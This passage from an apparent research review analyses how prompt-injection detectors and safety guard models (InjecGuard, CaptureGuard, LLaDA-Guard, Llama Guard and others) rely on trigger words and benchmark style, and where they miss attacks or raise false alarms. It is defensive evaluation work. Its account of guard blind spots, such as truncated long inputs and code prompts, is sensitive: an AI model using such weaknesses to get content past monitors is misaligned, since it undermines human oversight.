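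Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles in the training pictures made the networks robust, and that shape bias was mostly a by-product. They point out that the most robust network, trained on the blended pictures, had a fairly small shape bias. Whether that bias counts as small depends on the measure. Few of the network's answers matched the shape, but among the answers that matched either shape or texture, the share matching shape was still nearly three times that of the network trained on photographs. The result for outlines doesn't depend on the measure and is the stronger evidence.

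The ordinary network also seems to have had helpful features that it mostly did not use. Its accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43.0% to 77.3% when the researchers used blurred pictures to adjust only the scaling and shifting values in its normalisation layers.

These results come from small networks tested on random damage or tiny pixel changes, so they are only an analogy for text filters. They still suggest checking whether a method that reduces reliance on a cue also changes the training data in some other useful way.

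### Training against trigger words

Developers can also try to prevent shortcuts during training, instead of switching off the components behind the refusal shortcut in a finished guard. An early attempt dealt with the trigger words that set off prompt-injection detectors. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) first built a test called NotInject. They identified words much more prominent in attacks than in harmless prompts, then used GPT-4o-mini to write 339 harmless texts containing one, two or three of them. A typical harmless use is a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning. Li and colleagues later took their 113 trigger-word prompts from this collection.

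Li and Liu then trained a detector, InjecGuard, in four steps:

1. Train it on about 77,000 harmless prompts and injections.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token that it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens.
4. Add these texts to the training data and retrain the detector from scratch.

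| Detector | NotInject texts passed | Other harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard, step 1 only | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| InjecGuard, step 1 and a standard shortcut-removal method | 86.7% | – | 65.5% |
| InjecGuard, all four steps | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

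A good NotInject score doesn't show that a guard can detect attacks. Llama Guard 3 let through nearly all the harmless texts but also most of the attacks, which is unsurprising for a guard designed to detect harmful content in general.

The last two rows are more informative, because both versions of InjecGuard passed about 87% of the NotInject texts but one caught 12 percentage points more attacks than the other. Reliance on trigger words, at least as NotInject measures it, therefore doesn't determine how well a detector finds attacks. A detector can even catch more attacks while doing worse on NotInject. When Li and Liu added 435 injections in underrepresented formats, such as tables and log files, the share of attacks the detector caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject texts it passed fell from 75.2% to 64.3%.

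Li and Liu measured both trigger-word reliance and detection on other collections, and steps 2 to 4 improved both. But attack detection improved by only 1.4 points, and the 23-point improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the corrective training texts and the test using the same instructions, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that kind of text. On other harmless prompts, the improvement was 4.4 points.

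*PIDS-Bench* gives some reason for this suspicion. One of its detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on specially written test prompts. Many false alarms remained on the prompts from public collections, and adding more training prompts of the same kind didn't fix this. The researchers did not test training prompts that resembled those in the public collections, which might have worked better.

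Changing the threshold didn't help enough either. No setting achieved an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the harmless outside prompts. At that F1, the three detectors the researchers trained flagged, at best, an average of 23% to 28% of those prompts. The TF-IDF classifier, at 24%, did about as well as the two neural networks, so the more sophisticated models had no clear advantage over word counts on this test.

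The classifiers also generalised poorly in different ways. One of the neural networks caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code, although it caught nearly all attacks elsewhere. On legal text, the TF-IDF classifier caught as many attacks as before but flagged 25.2% of harmless prompts. A single score for performance on new data would not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms.

### Training on prompts from the right setting

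*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) bases its training examples on particular uses, such as a travel or programming assistant, to make them more realistic. Each prompt begins with an ordinary request, changes direction, and then adds either a harmful or a harmless instruction. The harmless prompts also contain trigger words from NotInject, so a detector can't rely on trigger words or the change of direction alone.

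CaptureGuard has a separate detector for each of three subjects. On new prompts of the same kind, the detectors missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of harmless prompts. CaptureGuard did worse than InjecGuard on outside tests. It let through 79.0% of the harmless texts in NotInject, compared with 87.3% for InjecGuard. It caught 54.8% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of injections planted in external material, compared with 68.3%.

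Kholkar and Ahuja measured both cue reliance and generalisation, but their results don't support their conclusion that CaptureGuard generalises effectively. Its scores were near-perfect on matched prompts but mediocre elsewhere. However, the comparison with InjecGuard may understate the value of their training data, because CaptureGuard trained on at most 64 tokens of each text and InjecGuard on up to 512. The shorter limit could cut off the part of a long document that contains the attack.

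The results for other detectors on the new prompts also look unreliable. In five of the six subjects, InjecGuard reportedly missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts. Reversing its outputs would have made it nearly perfect, so a mix-up of labels seems more likely than such a consistent failure. Another detector, FMOPS, reportedly flagged nothing, although it had flagged 94% of the harmless NotInject texts in Li and Liu's study.

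### A guard that compares two explanations

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model from *Safety Reconstructed*, is an attempt to avoid shortcuts by changing what the model learns to predict. An ordinary guard reads a text and predicts one word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion model, which fills in missing words anywhere in a text, and works the other way round:

1. Hide about 15% of the tokens in the text.
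2. Tell the model that the text is safe, and record how much probability it gives to the hidden tokens. Then do the same after telling it that the text is unsafe.
3. Repeat this with three random choices of hidden tokens and average the results.
4. Compare the two labels:

score = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe)

A score above 0 means that the text is more probable if it is unsafe, so the guard flags it.

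The LLaDA-Guard paper argues that an ordinary guard can learn any feature that separates the two labels, while LLaDA-Guard has to account for the whole text. But this doesn't rule out shortcuts. Like LLaDA-Guard, a naive Bayes classifier compares how probable a text is under each label. It usually only counts words, so one word that is far more common in unsafe text can still dominate the score.

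The researchers measured false alarms on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito. They also measured F1 on six other datasets not used to train LLaDA-Guard.

| Guard | PHTest prompts passed | Average F1, six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 87.9% | 84.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.0% | 84.8% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2% | 82.8% |
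| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94.8% | 78.1% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0% | 35.7% |

LLaDA-Guard raised far fewer false alarms than WildGuard on alarming but harmless prompts, while its F1 on the other datasets was practically the same, so the improvement is in false alarms and not in general accuracy. ShieldGemma passed almost everything on PHTest but had a very low F1, which again shows why PHTest results should be read alongside F1.

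LLaDA-Guard also raised no false alarms on NotInject, but the researchers did not test whether it catches injections, so that result is weaker evidence.

A more direct test of cue reliance used 250 safe responses, each paired once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. Each guard had to judge only the response, so its verdict should have stayed the same. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses labelled unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. It hardly rose for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. Changing the instructions may therefore solve this particular problem without a new kind of model.

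To isolate the effect of their method, the researchers also had LLaDA-Guard predict "safe" or "unsafe" directly, using the same trained weights. Average F1 on five datasets was about 4 points lower, with drops of 8 to 9 points on the two sets of responses and at most 2 points on the three sets of prompts. But the weights had been trained for the other method, so a fairer comparison would retrain the model to give direct verdicts. The direct version also used less computation, and extra computation can matter, as it may have when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned about rules step by step. The researchers didn't make this comparison on PHTest, so it doesn't show that the new method caused the drop in false alarms. The training data could have contributed too.

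### Why guards do worse on unseen prompts

If guards rely on the wording of public benchmarks, they should do worse on newly written prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones.

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Difference in points |
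|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

The size of the accuracy gap can be misleading because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that flags few prompts will be less accurate overall on the new set, even if its accuracy on harmful prompts and its accuracy on harmless prompts are the same in both sets.

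Llama Guard 3 is such a guard. Over the whole test, it judged 97.3% of harmless prompts correctly but only 21.8% of harmful ones. At those rates, it would score 50.8% on the public set and 27.0% on the new one, so the change in the mix of prompts accounts for about 24 points of its 26-point drop. Qwen3Guard judged 91.2% of harmless and 82.0% of harmful prompts correctly, so the change in mix accounts for only about 3 points of its 57-point drop, and most of the drop needs another explanation.

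Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or seen some of the prompts in training, but acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove this. The new prompts may also be harder. They were written to test suspected weaknesses, which could exaggerate the gap, and some of their labels are debatable. For instance, one published example of an attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which is reasonable to answer. Young reports strong agreement between annotators, but a guard's developers may still label some prompts differently.

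Young also recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as a guard that generalises well because its gap is small. But it was right only about half the time on either set, and a guard that flagged prompts by coin toss would have no gap.

The comparison didn't measure which cues the guards used, so it can't link the gap to shortcuts. A crossed design could help separate memorisation from reliance on style. Researchers would write both old and new requests in the benchmark's style and in a different one, and people would check that the rewording hadn't changed the harm. A guard that had memorised the public prompts would do worse on new requests even in the familiar style, while one that relied on the benchmark's style would handle those well but do worse on old requests in the unfamiliar style. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used part of this approach by writing new items in the style of MNLI, and their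 results suggested that the models relied more on cues in the wording than on memory.
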